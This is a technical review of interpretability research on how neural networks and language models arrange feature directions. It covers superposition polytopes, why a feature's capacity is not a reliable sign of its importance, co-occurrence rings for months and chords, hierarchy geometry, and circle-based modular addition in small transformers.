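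In both cases the answer is the number of dimensions divided by the number of features. The same holds for the other shapes, including the square antiprism, which is a cube with one face twisted by 45°.

| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Capacity of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | ¾ |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | ⅔ |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | ½ |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | ⅖ |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | ⅜ |

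*Spectral Superposition* proves a more general rule for layers whose capacities add up to the number of dimensions. In such a layer, multiplying a feature vector Wᵢ by the matrix WWᵀ scales it by a factor μ. The squared overlaps of feature i then add up to μ‖Wᵢ‖², and its capacity is ‖Wᵢ‖²/μ. Features with the same μ can therefore differ in capacity only if their vectors differ in length. For the triangle μ is 3/2, and for the pentagon it is 5/2.

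### Equal weights, unequal capacities

Five charges on an ordinary sphere form a triangular bipyramid, with three charges around the equator and one at each pole. Five features in three dimensions have ⅗ of a dimension each on average, but Elhage and colleagues found features at ⅔ and ½ together, with no cluster at ⅗.

The reason is that a bipyramid consists of two separate shapes. The triangle lies in the plane of the equator and the opposite pair lies at right angles to it, so the triangle's features don't overlap with the pair's. Each feature has the same capacity as it would if its shape stood alone, and the total is 3 × ⅔ + 2 × ½ = 3. Mathematicians call this construction a tegum product. An octahedron is another example, made of three opposite pairs at right angles to one another. Elhage and colleagues suggest that tegum products explain why familiar three-dimensional shapes appear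 in a layer with 30 dimensions, since the layer divides into small subspaces at right angles, each with its own polytope. This division may arise because it limits how many features can interfere at once. Scherlis and colleagues show that a layer always splits into blocks of this kind if it uses all of its available capacity. The capacities within each block add up to a whole number.

The five features in the bipyramid are equally important, with the same loss weight and the same sparsity, yet the three in the triangle each have a third more capacity than the two in the pair. An observer who took capacity as a sign of importance would rank the three above the two. Using the formula that Scherlis and colleagues derived for their own network, the observer would estimate that the triangle's features are 1.2 times as important as the pair's if features are active 20% of the time, and 1.33 times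 as important in the limit of extreme sparsity. A layer with 30 dimensions could hold 30 equally weighted features in ten triangles and 20 more in ten pairs, and the false ranking would then cover 50 features. Since the features are statistically identical, only the random initialization and the random order of the training data can determine which feature goes into which shape.

A feature's capacity can also change during training. Elhage and colleagues tracked the capacity of every feature in a model that ended with all its features in opposite pairs. Capacities stayed level for long stretches and then jumped, and some features swapped values. The loss fell suddenly at each jump, very slightly at the first and more at the second. Even though the loss weights and sparsity were constant throughout, ranking the features by capacity could have given different orders at two points in the same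 training run. The researchers suspect that the smooth loss curves of larger models also consist of many small jumps.

Elhage and colleagues thought some of this structure "too elegant to be true", and expected at least part of it to be specific to their toy model. Shi and colleagues add that the shapes change with the model, so a shape can only be interpreted together with the loss and data that produced it. The network of Scherlis and colleagues, for example, has a single large group. However, the unequal capacities only have to be possible in one network to show that capacity is not a general measure of loss weight.

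### Room bought by frequency alone

The pentagon described earlier, with five equally weighted features in two dimensions, shows a different source of error. Here the features really do differ, but in frequency. The loss explains why a more frequent feature gets more room. Suppose again that only one feature is active at a time and that the biases are zero, and let pᵢ be the probability that feature i is active. The loss is then proportional to

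Σᵢ pᵢIᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ<ⱼ (pᵢIⱼ + pⱼIᵢ) ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

The second sum counts interference in both directions. When feature i is active, it disturbs the readout of feature j, and the weight of j sets the penalty. The reverse happens when j is active.

Now let four features have a frequency of 0.05 and a loss weight of 1, and compare two ways of making the fifth one count for more:

- If its frequency doubles to 0.1, pᵢIᵢ is 0.1 for the fifth feature, and the factor on each of its overlaps is 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15.
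- If its loss weight doubles to 2 instead, pᵢIᵢ is again 0.1, and the factor on each overlap is 0.05 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.15.

The two networks have exactly the same loss and therefore the same best arrangement. Under these assumptions, nobody could tell from the directions whether the fifth feature was more common or more heavily weighted. The losses are only approximately equal in trained networks, which have biases and sometimes have several features active at once. But an observer would still have to know the frequencies, or detect the small departures from equality, to separate the two causes.

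A similar comparison explains why the pentagon collapses. Leaving out the fifth feature adds a loss proportional to its frequency. Keeping it places all five directions about 72° apart in the plane, so the other four features overlap positively with their neighbours, and those four are as frequent as before. As the fifth feature becomes rarer, the loss from leaving it out falls faster than the loss from keeping it. At some frequency the two loss curves cross, and the best arrangement becomes two opposite pairs with the fifth feature at zero. Elhage and colleagues confirmed this crossing in their trained models. They also found two-dimensional networks hard to train, and had to fit each one several times and keep the run with the lowest loss. A single run near the threshold might therefore end in the worse arrangement, so a feature could have a direction in one run and none in the next.

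The network makes the directions longer than 1 to compensate for the negative biases that filter out interference. A corner's distance from the unit circle therefore mainly reflects how much positive interference there is, so the lengths aren't a reliable guide to the model's priorities either.

### Clusters in place of polytopes

Prieto and colleagues contrast the regular polytopes of toy models with the structures that earlier studies found in language models, where related features cluster together and the months of the year form a circle. Features in a cluster have large positive overlaps, the opposite of what uniform superposition predicts. Prieto and colleagues attribute the clustering to correlations between features, which uniform superposition excludes by assumption.

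Rigid shapes are also less necessary in large models. *Representational Capacity* (2026) notes that the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit into a space can grow exponentially with its dimension, so thousands of dimensions can hold a great many features with only a little overlap between any two. The five features of a pentagon share only two dimensions, so they can't avoid larger overlaps. Even if a language model contained a few triangles and opposite pairs, their capacities would indicate loss weight no better than they do in a toy network.

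### Categories as simplices

Polytopes of another kind appear in one well-known study of language models, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024). The study looks at the last step of a model's calculation, where every token (a word or a piece of a word) has an output vector, and the dot product of that vector with the final activation gives the token's score. Park and colleagues first whitened the output vectors, stretching and squeezing the space until the vectors had the same variance in every direction. For a category such as "mammal", they then looked for a direction along which all mammal words have about the same dot product and other words have a dot product near zero. The category's vector points in this direction, and its length is the shared dot product.

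Park and colleagues define the polytope of a concept such as {mammal, bird, reptile, fish} as the smallest convex shape containing the vectors of all its values. They prove that for a "natural" concept this shape is a simplex, which has one more corner than it has dimensions, like a triangle or a tetrahedron. To test whether the vectors exist, they took 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. They estimated each vector in Gemma-2B from 70% of the category's words and tested it on the rest. For nouns, the held-out words had projections close to 1, on a scale where random words are close to 0. When they shuffled the output vectors among the tokens, the held-out words' projections were also close to 0.

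In a toy network, a tetrahedron represents four unrelated features that have to share three dimensions, and its regular shape keeps the interference between them equal and low. In a language model, the tetrahedron for {mammal, bird, reptile, fish} represents four values of one concept in a space with 2,048 dimensions. This tetrahedron need not be regular, and it would exist even if the model had dimensions to spare. Its shape therefore does not show how the model allocates limited dimensions, let alone which of the four animal classes it prioritizes.

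A critique, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, argues that these simplices need not reflect anything the model has learned. It repeated the analysis with five nonsense categories of about a hundred unrelated objects each, and these also formed a simplex. Animal categories formed simplices even in a random, untrained output matrix. This happens because a random point in a space with thousands of dimensions almost never falls inside the polytope spanned by a handful of other points, so any few vectors are likely to be corners of the polytope they span.

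The critique also challenges a second result. Park and colleagues prove that the vector for a category is at right angles to the differences between its subcategories, so that making "animal" more likely does not favour birds over mammals. The critique's example is a model with six tokens, a to f, and six dimensions, where whitening puts all the token vectors at right angles to one another. Tokens a, b and c are "bleggs", a is a "lant" and b is a "nant". Under the length rule above, the vector for "blegg" is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0, 0, 0) and the difference between "lant" and "nant" is (1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0). Their dot product is zero, so they are at right angles even though the categories are meaningless.

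In a reply, Park agreed that the original experiments had too few baselines and reported new ones. Shuffled vectors produced right angles when the words for the subcategory were also among the words for the category, so nested word lists alone can produce the effect. When Park split the words into lists that didn't overlap, the right angles disappeared for the shuffled vectors but remained for the real ones. This is good evidence that the model's output vectors reflect the hierarchy of meanings. On the simplices, Park defended only the definition, from which the polytopes follow naturally, so the objection that random categories also form simplices still stands.

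Training can produce simplices too. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) reviews work on neural collapse, in which the final layer of a classifier gathers the examples of each class near one corner of a simplex. Later researchers treated the next token as a class and found a similar structure in the learning dynamics of language models. This simplex forms because the model is trained to tell classes apart, and it can arise even when dimensions are not scarce.

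### Token vectors and how often tokens occur

Tokens are convenient features for a test of frequency because they are easy to count. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* takes each token's output vector as its feature direction and measures these vectors in models from the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia families, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Every token had a non-zero vector in every model, although there were far more tokens than dimensions. When the vectors were rescaled to length 1, the mean squared overlap between them fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions. Their average length before rescaling hardly depended on m.

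These overlaps imply very small capacities. In a model with 50,000 tokens, 4,096 dimensions and token vectors of equal length, a token whose squared overlap with each of the others averages 1/4,096 has a capacity of about 1/(1 + 49,999/4,096), or 0.076 of a dimension. Vectors pointing in random directions would have about the same capacity, since the dot product of two random unit vectors in m dimensions has a variance of 1/m. The 1/m trend alone is therefore not evidence of an ordered packing.

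The same paper does find an effect of frequency in its toy model, where 1,000 features have equal loss weights and some are much more common than others. With an optimiser that pushes all lengths towards 1, the directions split into two groups. The more frequent features had lengths above 1 and small overlaps. The rarer ones had lengths below 1 and larger overlaps, because they had to share the remaining space. In the networks of Guo and colleagues, more frequent features had shorter vectors. The training methods differed, so a long vector has no fixed meaning even in toy models.

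For the language models, the paper reports overlaps only as averages over all pairs of tokens, so it doesn't show whether common tokens have more room than rare ones. The effect may be weaker than in the toy model, where the group with small overlaps had at most about m²/2 members. With 4,096 dimensions, this limit is more than eight million, far above the size of any of these vocabularies, so rare tokens need not be crowded together for lack of space. They may still lie close to tokens that can replace them, as "cats" can replace "dogs" after "I like".

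### Isolation in larger models

Features share space differently as models grow. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, studied single neurons instead of directions. They ran two independently trained language models on the same text of about 10 million tokens and looked for pairs of neurons, one in each model, whose activations matched each other better than they matched any other neuron's. They call these Rosetta neurons. Their number grew as a power of the total neuron count, with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7, so a model with 50 times as many neurons would have only about 7 to 15 times as many Rosetta neurons. Untrained networks had very few matches and did not show this trend.

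Dravid and colleagues explain the exponent with a model of how a network divides its neurons among features. They rank features by importance, with the feature of rank r having importance w = r^(−β) for some β above 1. Each feature has an isolation score s, which measures how far it dominates the neuron that represents it best. The network maximises the sum of w log(1 + s) over all features, while the scores can add up to at most a fixed multiple of the number of neurons N. As in the analysis of Scherlis and colleagues, the marginal value w/(1 + s) must be equal for all features with a partial share, which gives

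s = (r₀/r)^β − 1

for features ranked above a cutoff r₀, and s = 0 for the rest. The cutoff grows as N^(1/β), so the observed exponents correspond to a β between about 1.4 and 2. (Isolation is a stricter condition than capacity. Two features can each have a whole dimension and still be mixed in every neuron, if their directions lie between the neuron axes.)

In this model, more important features are always better isolated, but a feature's isolation score also depends on the size of the network. With β = 2 and a cutoff of 100, the feature ranked 150th has a score of 0. In a network with four times as many neurons, the cutoff is 200 and the same feature has a score of (200/150)² − 1, or 0.78, although its importance has not changed.

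The Pythia models, all trained on the same mixture of data, show a shift of this kind. As the models got larger, the text that most strongly activated their Rosetta neurons came more from code and mathematics and less from general prose. One neuron in Pythia-6.9B responds so selectively to JavaScript that Dravid and colleagues could use it to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection in several programming languages, with a score of 0.98 on F1, a combined measure of precision and completeness that is at most 1. A neuron that also responded to JavaScript but had no match in the other model scored 0.09.

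These results fit the allocation model, but they don't test its claim about importance. Dravid and colleagues did not measure how much each feature lowers the loss, and their "importance" combines frequency, predictiveness and relevance to the task. A neuron devoted to JavaScript could mean that JavaScript is common in the training data, that recognising it greatly improves prediction, or that the language model is large enough to have a separate neuron for a feature that smaller models mix with others.

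## How co-occurring words produce clusters and circles

JavaScript keywords tend to occur in the same files, and "Christmas" tends to occur near "December". The features in the toy networks that produced polytopes had no such correlations. Correlations change which arrangement of directions has the lowest loss, even if each feature's frequency and loss weight stay the same.

### Features that are active together

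Elhage and colleagues created correlated features by grouping them into sets and using one random draw to determine whether a whole set was zero. When a set was active, its features still took independent values. An image classifier might have one such set for animals (fur, ears and eyes) and another for buildings (corners, windows and doors). The researchers also made anticorrelated sets, in which at most one feature could be active at a time.

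"Toy Models of Superposition" describes a rough "order of preferences" in the trained networks. Given enough room, the networks represented correlated features at right angles to one another, which avoids interference between features that are often active at once. With less room, they placed the features' directions as close together as possible, so that they overlapped positively. With less still, they merged the features into one direction. Anticorrelated features tended to overlap negatively, which does no harm if they are never active together.

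Features can also overlap because they are related. *Spectral Superposition* calls this structural interference, as opposed to incidental interference between features that just happen to rarely occur together. In its example, the features for the moves of a hand game overlap with one another, as do those for the sides of a coin, but the two groups don't overlap with each other.

Elhage and colleagues studied a network with six features in three correlated pairs. When the features were very sparse, they formed a hexagon with the members of each pair side by side. As the features became more frequent, each pair gradually merged into a single direction, and in the densest case the network did the same as PCA.

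The losses for two features in one dimension explain why. Suppose features a and b are only ever active together, which happens with probability p, and their values are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1.

- If the two directions are opposite, both errors again equal the smaller value, and the loss is p/3.
- If the network represents only a, the loss is p/3 − p²/4, the same as for independent features.
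- If both features have the same direction, with length 1/√2, both readouts equal the average of the two values. Each is wrong by half the difference between them, and the loss is p/12.

For sparse features, merging therefore has about a quarter of the loss of either alternative. Independent features of the same frequency would instead form an opposite pair. Capacity is ½ in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

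Correlations also make it more likely that separate training runs place the same features next to each other. In *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained ten small classifiers with six classes and two dimensions, and checked whether the same classes overlapped in each. The similarity between two runs averaged 0.18 for uncorrelated inputs, 0.47 for inputs correlated in pairs, and 0.92 for what they call global correlations. With 90 classes in 30 dimensions, the similarity under global correlations was still 0.80. So if several models arrange their concepts in the same way, the reason may be that they learned from data with the same correlations, and the agreement is not evidence that the arrangement reflects the models' priorities.

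### Interference that helps

Real text has far richer correlations than pairs and triples. To study them, Prieto and colleagues trained Elhage's network on about 1.6 million of their Wikipedia word lists. Each list covers a stretch of 20 lines or paragraphs from the WikiText-103 collection, with a 1 for each of the 10,000 words that is present and a 0 for each that is absent. The vocabulary leaves out words such as "the". Before the ReLU, the readout for word i is

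‖Wᵢ‖²fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)fⱼ + bᵢ

where fᵢ is 1 if the word is present. The first part is the word's own signal, and the sum is the interference from all the other words in the stretch.

Interference is noise in a polytope, but it can be useful when two words always appear together. If the two words share a direction of length 1/√2, each readout gets ½ from the word itself and ½ from its partner, which adds up to the correct value of 1. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference. If one word appeared alone, both readouts would be ½, which is too low for the word that is present and too high for the one that is absent.

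If all the lists varied along only m directions, a network with m dimensions could reproduce them perfectly without a ReLU by projecting onto those directions, as PCA does. Real text only approximates this. The variation outside those directions creates false signals, which the network can still suppress with a ReLU and negative biases. The network can therefore use projection and suppression together, even for a single word.

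For example, when "Christmas" is the only word in the input, the network reconstructs it with a value of just 0.2. In ordinary text, words such as "December" and "day" add to this value, and in 81% of the held-out stretches that contain "Christmas", the other words bring the readout closer to 1. If a stretch contains "December" but not "Christmas", the negative bias and the ReLU suppress most of the false readout. Because the network relies on the other words, it reconstructs "Christmas" poorly in unusual contexts.

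The effect is stronger for the Beatles. The network recovers almost nothing from "Beatles" or a band member's surname presented alone, yet it explains more than half of the variance of each of these words in real text. Context improves the reconstruction of "Beatles" in 81% of the stretches of text that contain it. For "mbar", a unit of pressure, context helps in every stretch, because of nearby words like "barometric". Testing these words one at a time would suggest that the network had hardly learned them.

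### Clusters and rings under pressure

If words help to reconstruct one another, words that occur together should have similar directions. With 200 dimensions for the 10,000 words, Prieto and colleagues found clear clusters of verbs, proper names and sports terms. A cluster of science words had separate regions for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. With 800 dimensions the clusters were weaker, but they returned when the researchers added weight decay, a penalty on the squares of the weights.

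Weight decay has this effect because words that share directions need smaller weights. If each of 10,000 words has a vector of length 1, the squared lengths add up to 10,000. With a projection onto 800 dimensions, they add up to only 800. Developers commonly train language models with weight decay, so Prieto and colleagues suggest that the same pressure helps explain the clusters in those models.

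A word can fall in a sensible cluster even when the network represents it poorly. Prieto and colleagues selected the words for which the network explained less than 30% of the variance, and these words still formed meaningful clusters. The network had placed them along directions shared with related words, but hadn't kept enough information to recover each one. An observer who sees a rare disease correctly grouped with medical terms could therefore wrongly infer that the network can distinguish it from other diseases.

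The months form a ring for a similar reason. In the Wikipedia text, "January" occurs with "February" and "December" more often than with "August". Prieto and colleagues first applied PCA to the raw word lists, before training any network, and the twelve months already formed a circle. The vectors that a network with 1,000 dimensions learned for the months formed the same circle, with "Christmas" and "summer" pointing towards the months they occur with. The days of the week formed a ring in a network trained on a different collection of web text. (Correlation isn't the only possible source of rings, since networks trained on modular addition learn them from uncorrelated inputs.)

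The circle also depends on the network having few dimensions relative to the number of features. The researchers generated artificial data for twelve features with the correlations of an idealised calendar, then varied the number of dimensions while keeping the correlations the same. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten, it arranged them in opposite pairs. With twelve, it gave each feature its own dimension.

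### From intervals to waves

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives the circle mathematically. Its proofs concern word embeddings, which are simpler than language models. Methods such as word2vec assign each word one fixed vector, based only on which words occur near each other. The proofs build on *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025), which gives an exact solution for the training of a close approximation to word2vec, so the final vectors can be calculated from the statistics of the text.

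Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i, and Pᵢⱼ the probability of finding words i and j close together. The relevant statistic is

M*ᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

It is zero if the two words occur together as often as chance would produce, positive if they do so more often, and negative if less. Training makes the dot product of each pair of word vectors match M*ᵢⱼ as closely as the number of dimensions allows. The directions along which the vectors vary most then come from the eigenvectors of M* with the largest eigenvalues. (An eigenvector is a list of numbers, here one per word, that multiplication by M* only rescales, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor.)

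The circle follows in three steps.

1. Assume that the co-occurrence of two months depends only on the interval between them, apart from their frequencies, so that Pᵢⱼ = PᵢPⱼC, where C is a function of the interval. Then M*ᵢⱼ = 2(C − 1)/(C + 1), and both frequencies have cancelled.
2. In the table of M* for the twelve months, each row is now the row above it, shifted by one place. Multiplying such a table by a wave that runs smoothly round the year gives the same wave at a different height. The eigenvectors are therefore waves with one, two, three or more cycles per year. Each number of cycles has a sine and a cosine with the same eigenvalue, and plotting one against the other gives a circle.
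3. The eigenvalues depend on how M* falls as the interval grows. In Wikipedia the fall is roughly exponential. If the year runs from −1 to 1, with its ends joined, M* is approximately proportional to exp(−Δx/σ) for an interval Δx, plus smaller terms for going round the year more than once. The amplitude of the wave with n cycles is then

aₙ = √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²))

This formula is exact in the limit of many evenly spaced words. The year has length 2 in these units, so σ = 0.5 means that the association between months falls by a factor of e, about 2.7, over three months. The variance along a wave's direction is proportional to the square of its amplitude:

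- For one cycle, a₁² = 1/(1 + 2.47) = 0.288.
- For two cycles, a₂² = 1/(1 + 9.87) = 0.092.

The yearly circle therefore has about 3.1 times the variance of the half-yearly one. The exact formula for twelve months gives a ratio of 2.9, with 56% of the total variance in the yearly circle and 19% in the half-yearly one. Because the yearly circle has the most variance, a plot of the top two principal components shows a simple ring. A third component adds part of the half-yearly wave, which bends the ring into a saddle, like the rim of a potato crisp.

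If the association fell three times as fast, with σ = 1/6, the ratio would be only 1.6, because the table of M* would contain sharper detail that slow waves can't reproduce. So we can use the relative sizes of the circles to infer how quickly the association between months falls as the interval between them grows.

The symmetry assumption holds well enough to be useful. In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) repeated the analysis on a Wikipedia sample of 17 million words. The average co-occurrence for each interval between months explained 87% of the variance among individual pairs of months. The first four components of the word vectors matched the predicted circles with an average cosine of 0.96, compared with 0.35 when they shuffled the names of the months. Karkada and colleagues also found the predicted pattern in the activations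 of a language model. Their formula usually gets the overall size of the rings wrong, even when the relative sizes are right. They attribute this to the negative eigenvalues of M*, which the simple version of the theory leaves out.

### A ring of months without pairs of months

The ring does not depend only on sentences such as "open from May to September", which mention two months together. Karkada and colleagues simulated deleting these sentences by setting the co-occurrence of every pair of months in their Wikipedia table to its chance value, which makes M* zero for all of them. They then computed new 1,000-dimensional vectors for a vocabulary of 25,000 words, and the months still formed a ring in the correct order. (They left "May" out of the PCA because it is also a verb.) The dot products between the new vectors even came close to the month-to-month values that they had erased.

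The missing information came from other words. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite, so each month has a distinctive pattern of co-occurrence with seasonal words. Ten highly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the twelve months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, were not.

To explain this, Karkada and colleagues treat the time of year as a hidden variable that influences many words. Word i has a peak season tᵢ, and its frequency at time t is Pᵢ(1 + g(t − tᵢ)), where g is highest at the peak and averages zero over the year. If words occur independently once the season is fixed, averaging over the year gives

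Pᵢⱼ = PᵢPⱼ(1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ))

where K depends only on the interval between the two peaks. This is the symmetry that the earlier argument had to assume. For example, suppose that every seasonal word is 50% more frequent than average at its peak and 50% less frequent half a year later, following a cosine wave. Two words with the same peak then occur together 12.5% more often than chance, and two words with opposite peaks 12.5% less often. These percentages are the same for common and rare words.

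The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words. Changing the 144 entries for pairs of months therefore makes little difference when hundreds of other words have the same seasonal pattern. Karkada and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which analogies involving words such as "king" and "queen" also still held after the deletion of every sentence containing a pair of the words involved.

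The ring thus comes from the seasonal vocabulary as a whole. It would appear even if writers never mentioned two months together, so a clear ring is weak evidence that the months themselves have any special role in a model.

### Chords, stars and family trees

A calendar has the symmetry of a circle, but the same reasoning works for other symmetries. Storan and colleagues prove that whenever a group of transformations leaves the co-occurrence of a family of words unchanged, that group determines the possible shapes of the embedding. The text determines only how much of each shape appears.

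The theory was tested on 371 Bach chorales. How often the 24 major and minor chords occur together barely changes when all the chords are moved up or down by the same amount, or inverted so that major and minor swap. The theory predicts two interleaved rings, one of major chords and one of minor. The chord vectors formed these rings, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98 to the prediction, in the order musicians call the circle of fifths.

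For stars and constellations, the relevant symmetry is rotation of the sky, and the theory predicts waves on a sphere. Storan and colleagues found them in the activations of five of the seven language models they examined. Four star guides totaling 131,000 words produced a rougher version of the same sphere. A general Wikipedia sample about 130 times larger did not, because most of its uses of the relevant words had nothing to do with the sky. The result depended more on how the words occurred together than on the amount of text.

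Storan and colleagues point out that many families of words have no such symmetry, and that their theorems apply to word embeddings, so only observation supports extending them to language models. Similar explanations exist for families without this symmetry. Korchinski, Karkada and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, derive the parallelograms behind analogies from yes-or-no attributes that influence which words occur together. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, derive the geometry of hierarchies from word co-occurrence. Their hierarchies are like those in WordNet, where an owl is a bird and a bird is an animal.

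Nava and Wyart observe that words closer together in the hierarchy co-occur more, after correcting for their frequencies. They prove that, in a regular tree with this property, the main components separate large branches before small ones. In a tree of organisms, the second component separates plants from animals, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. They found this order in word2vec vectors and in the output vectors of Gemma 2B, one of the models in which Park and colleagues had studied categories. The near right angles between a category and its subdivisions may therefore come from the statistics of word pairs, without any special mechanism for hierarchies.

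The theory also predicts how much variance each split receives. For a tree of seven words (organism, plant, animal, flower, tree, bird and fish) and the decay rate that Nava and Wyart fitted to organisms, the split between plants and animals has 1.5 times the variance of the split between birds and fish. The calculation gives every word equal weight. The plant–animal split has more variance only because it covers more of the tree, so the difference in variance is not evidence that one distinction is more important than the other.

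### What the size of a ring depends on

Suppose writers began to use "August" twice as often, in the same mix of contexts. Pᵢ for "August" would double, as would every Pᵢⱼ that involves it, so M* would not change. The vector for "August" would keep its length and place in the ring. Under the symmetry assumption, the size of the ring reflects how strongly the months are associated at each interval, regardless of how often any one month appears.

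The formula doesn't include loss weight either. The approximation to word2vec minimises the squared difference between the dot products and M*, with the same weight on every pair of words. If there are enough dimensions to match M* exactly, placing more weight on the months would not change the ring's size, since there would be no error left to reduce. With fewer dimensions, extra weight could help keep the ring in the embedding by displacing something else. The formula also doesn't include what a model later does with the months. Two models trained on text with the same co-occurrences would start with the same ring, even if only one of them later needed dates, for example to schedule harvests.

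When writers give some topics more attention, they can distort a ring or a curve by changing the associations between words. The vectors for historical years form an open curve, and Karkada and colleagues found kinks in it at the two world wars. They attribute the kinks to the many Wikipedia articles about wartime events, which break the rule that the association between two years depends only on the interval between them. The kinks reflect what Wikipedia's contributors wrote about, and they would appear in any model that learned from those articles.

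Frequency does matter in the bag-of-words network of Prieto and colleagues, which reconstructs the words themselves. Its use of correlations depends on the covariance of two words, Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ, which is not divided by their frequencies. The probabilities now refer to whole stretches of text. The table compares a pair of common words with a pair of rare ones, when both pairs occur together twice as often as expected by chance.

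| Quantity | Each word in 10% of stretches | Each word in 1% of stretches |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding both words | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| M* for the pair | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Covariance of the pair | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Loss from always guessing one word's average | 0.09 | 0.0099 |

The two pairs are equally associated and have the same M*. But the common pair's covariance is a hundred times larger, and leaving out a common word adds about nine times as much to the loss as leaving out a rare one. Frequency therefore affects which correlations the network keeps and how much space it gives each word, even though all words have the same loss weight.

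Prieto and colleagues saw this in a network with 800 dimensions. They counted a word as recovered if a readout explained at least half of its variance. A linear readout recovered the 522 most frequent words, and another 4,073 needed a readout with a ReLU. The other 5,405 presumably could not be recovered with either. A linear readout can succeed because related words supply the rest of the signal or because the word's direction is almost at right angles to the others, and the test doesn't show which applies to a given word.

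The months show that words can move between the two cases. As the researchers added dimensions, the vectors for the months approached right angles and their ring disappeared, while the first ten Roman numerals, which are rarer, still formed an ordered curve. (One caption in the paper's appendix gives the opposite order, but the main text and the plotted vectors support the order given here.) At that size, someone looking for orderly shapes would have found the Roman numerals and missed the months, to which the network had allocated more capacity.

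## Whether language models calculate with the circles of days and months

A ring of months can form in a network that never has to work with dates, because the ring follows from which words occur together. Calendar sums are a natural way to test whether a language model also uses its ring. "What month is six months after August?" is a problem in modular addition, where the count starts again after reaching a fixed number, the modulus. The modulus is 12 for months, 7 for days of the week and 24 for hours. Small networks trained only on modular addition solve it with circles, so researchers had good reason to expect the same of language models.

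### Adding on a clock face

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that when numbers are placed on a circle, adding their angles makes the sum wrap around without an extra step. A network could instead place numbers along a straight line and add their lengths, but a sum larger than the modulus would run off the end. On a clock face, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. They add up to 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, the position of 1, and three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock.

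*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) found that small transformers (the type of network behind language models) learn this method. Let p be the modulus and w = 2πk/p, where k is the whole number of times the numbers wind round the circle.

1. The network turns each input number a into the point (cos wa, sin wa).
2. It combines the points for a and b with the angle-addition formulas, such as cos(wa + wb) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb. The result is the point for a + b.
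3. It gives each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct.

On a single circle, a wrong answer can score almost as high as the right one. Suppose the modulus is 59 and k is 17. An answer that is wrong by 7 is 7 × 17 = 119 steps away, or two full turns and one step, so it misses by only 6° and scores 0.99 instead of 1. On circles with k = 3 and k = 44, the same answer scores −0.62 and 0.19. Adding the scores from all three circles gives 3 for the right answer and 0.56 for the wrong one. The networks of Nanda and colleagues used between three and eight values of k, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025). *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) shows that the values a network uses depend on its random starting weights, so the choice of circles is not evidence of which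 numbers matter most.

Prieto and colleagues tested how much such a network depends on its circles. They trained one to add the numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113, using a 100-dimensional vector for each number, and it reached 100% accuracy. They then kept only the part of each vector that holds the relevant sines and cosines and replaced the rest, more than 90% of the dimensions, with its average. Accuracy was still 94%. When they removed the sines and cosines and kept the rest, accuracy fell to 3%, not far above the 0.9% expected from guessing.

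Co-occurrence can't explain these circles, because each pair of numbers appeared only once in the data. Prieto and colleagues attribute them to "value-coding features", quantities that a network's calculation requires, such as a sine or a map coordinate. The circle appears because the network represents both a sine and a cosine. A second network, trained to predict whether one American city lies north, south, east or west of another, learned a map of the United States in the same way. Keeping only the two map coordinates lowered its accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing them lowered it to 22%.

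### One circle, two methods

Two networks can both need a circle but calculate with it differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two types of one-layer network on addition with a modulus of 59. The number vectors formed circles in both types. One type used the method above, which the researchers call the clock. The other lacked the attention mechanism that makes multiplying two inputs easy, and used a method they call the pizza.

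The pizza method takes the midpoint between the points for a and b. For every pair with the same sum, the midpoint lies on the same line through the centre, so the network can find the sum by checking which slice of the circle the midpoint falls in. This needs only averages and absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLUs. It fails when the two points are opposite each other. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The score for each candidate is therefore

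|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor shrinks to zero as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle.

Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle from the number vectors to find out which method a network used. The pizza network's accuracy dropped to zero at certain distances between a and b, as the formula predicts, while the clock network's accuracy did not depend on distance. The pizza network's accuracy rose from 32.8% with one circle to 91.4% with three, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

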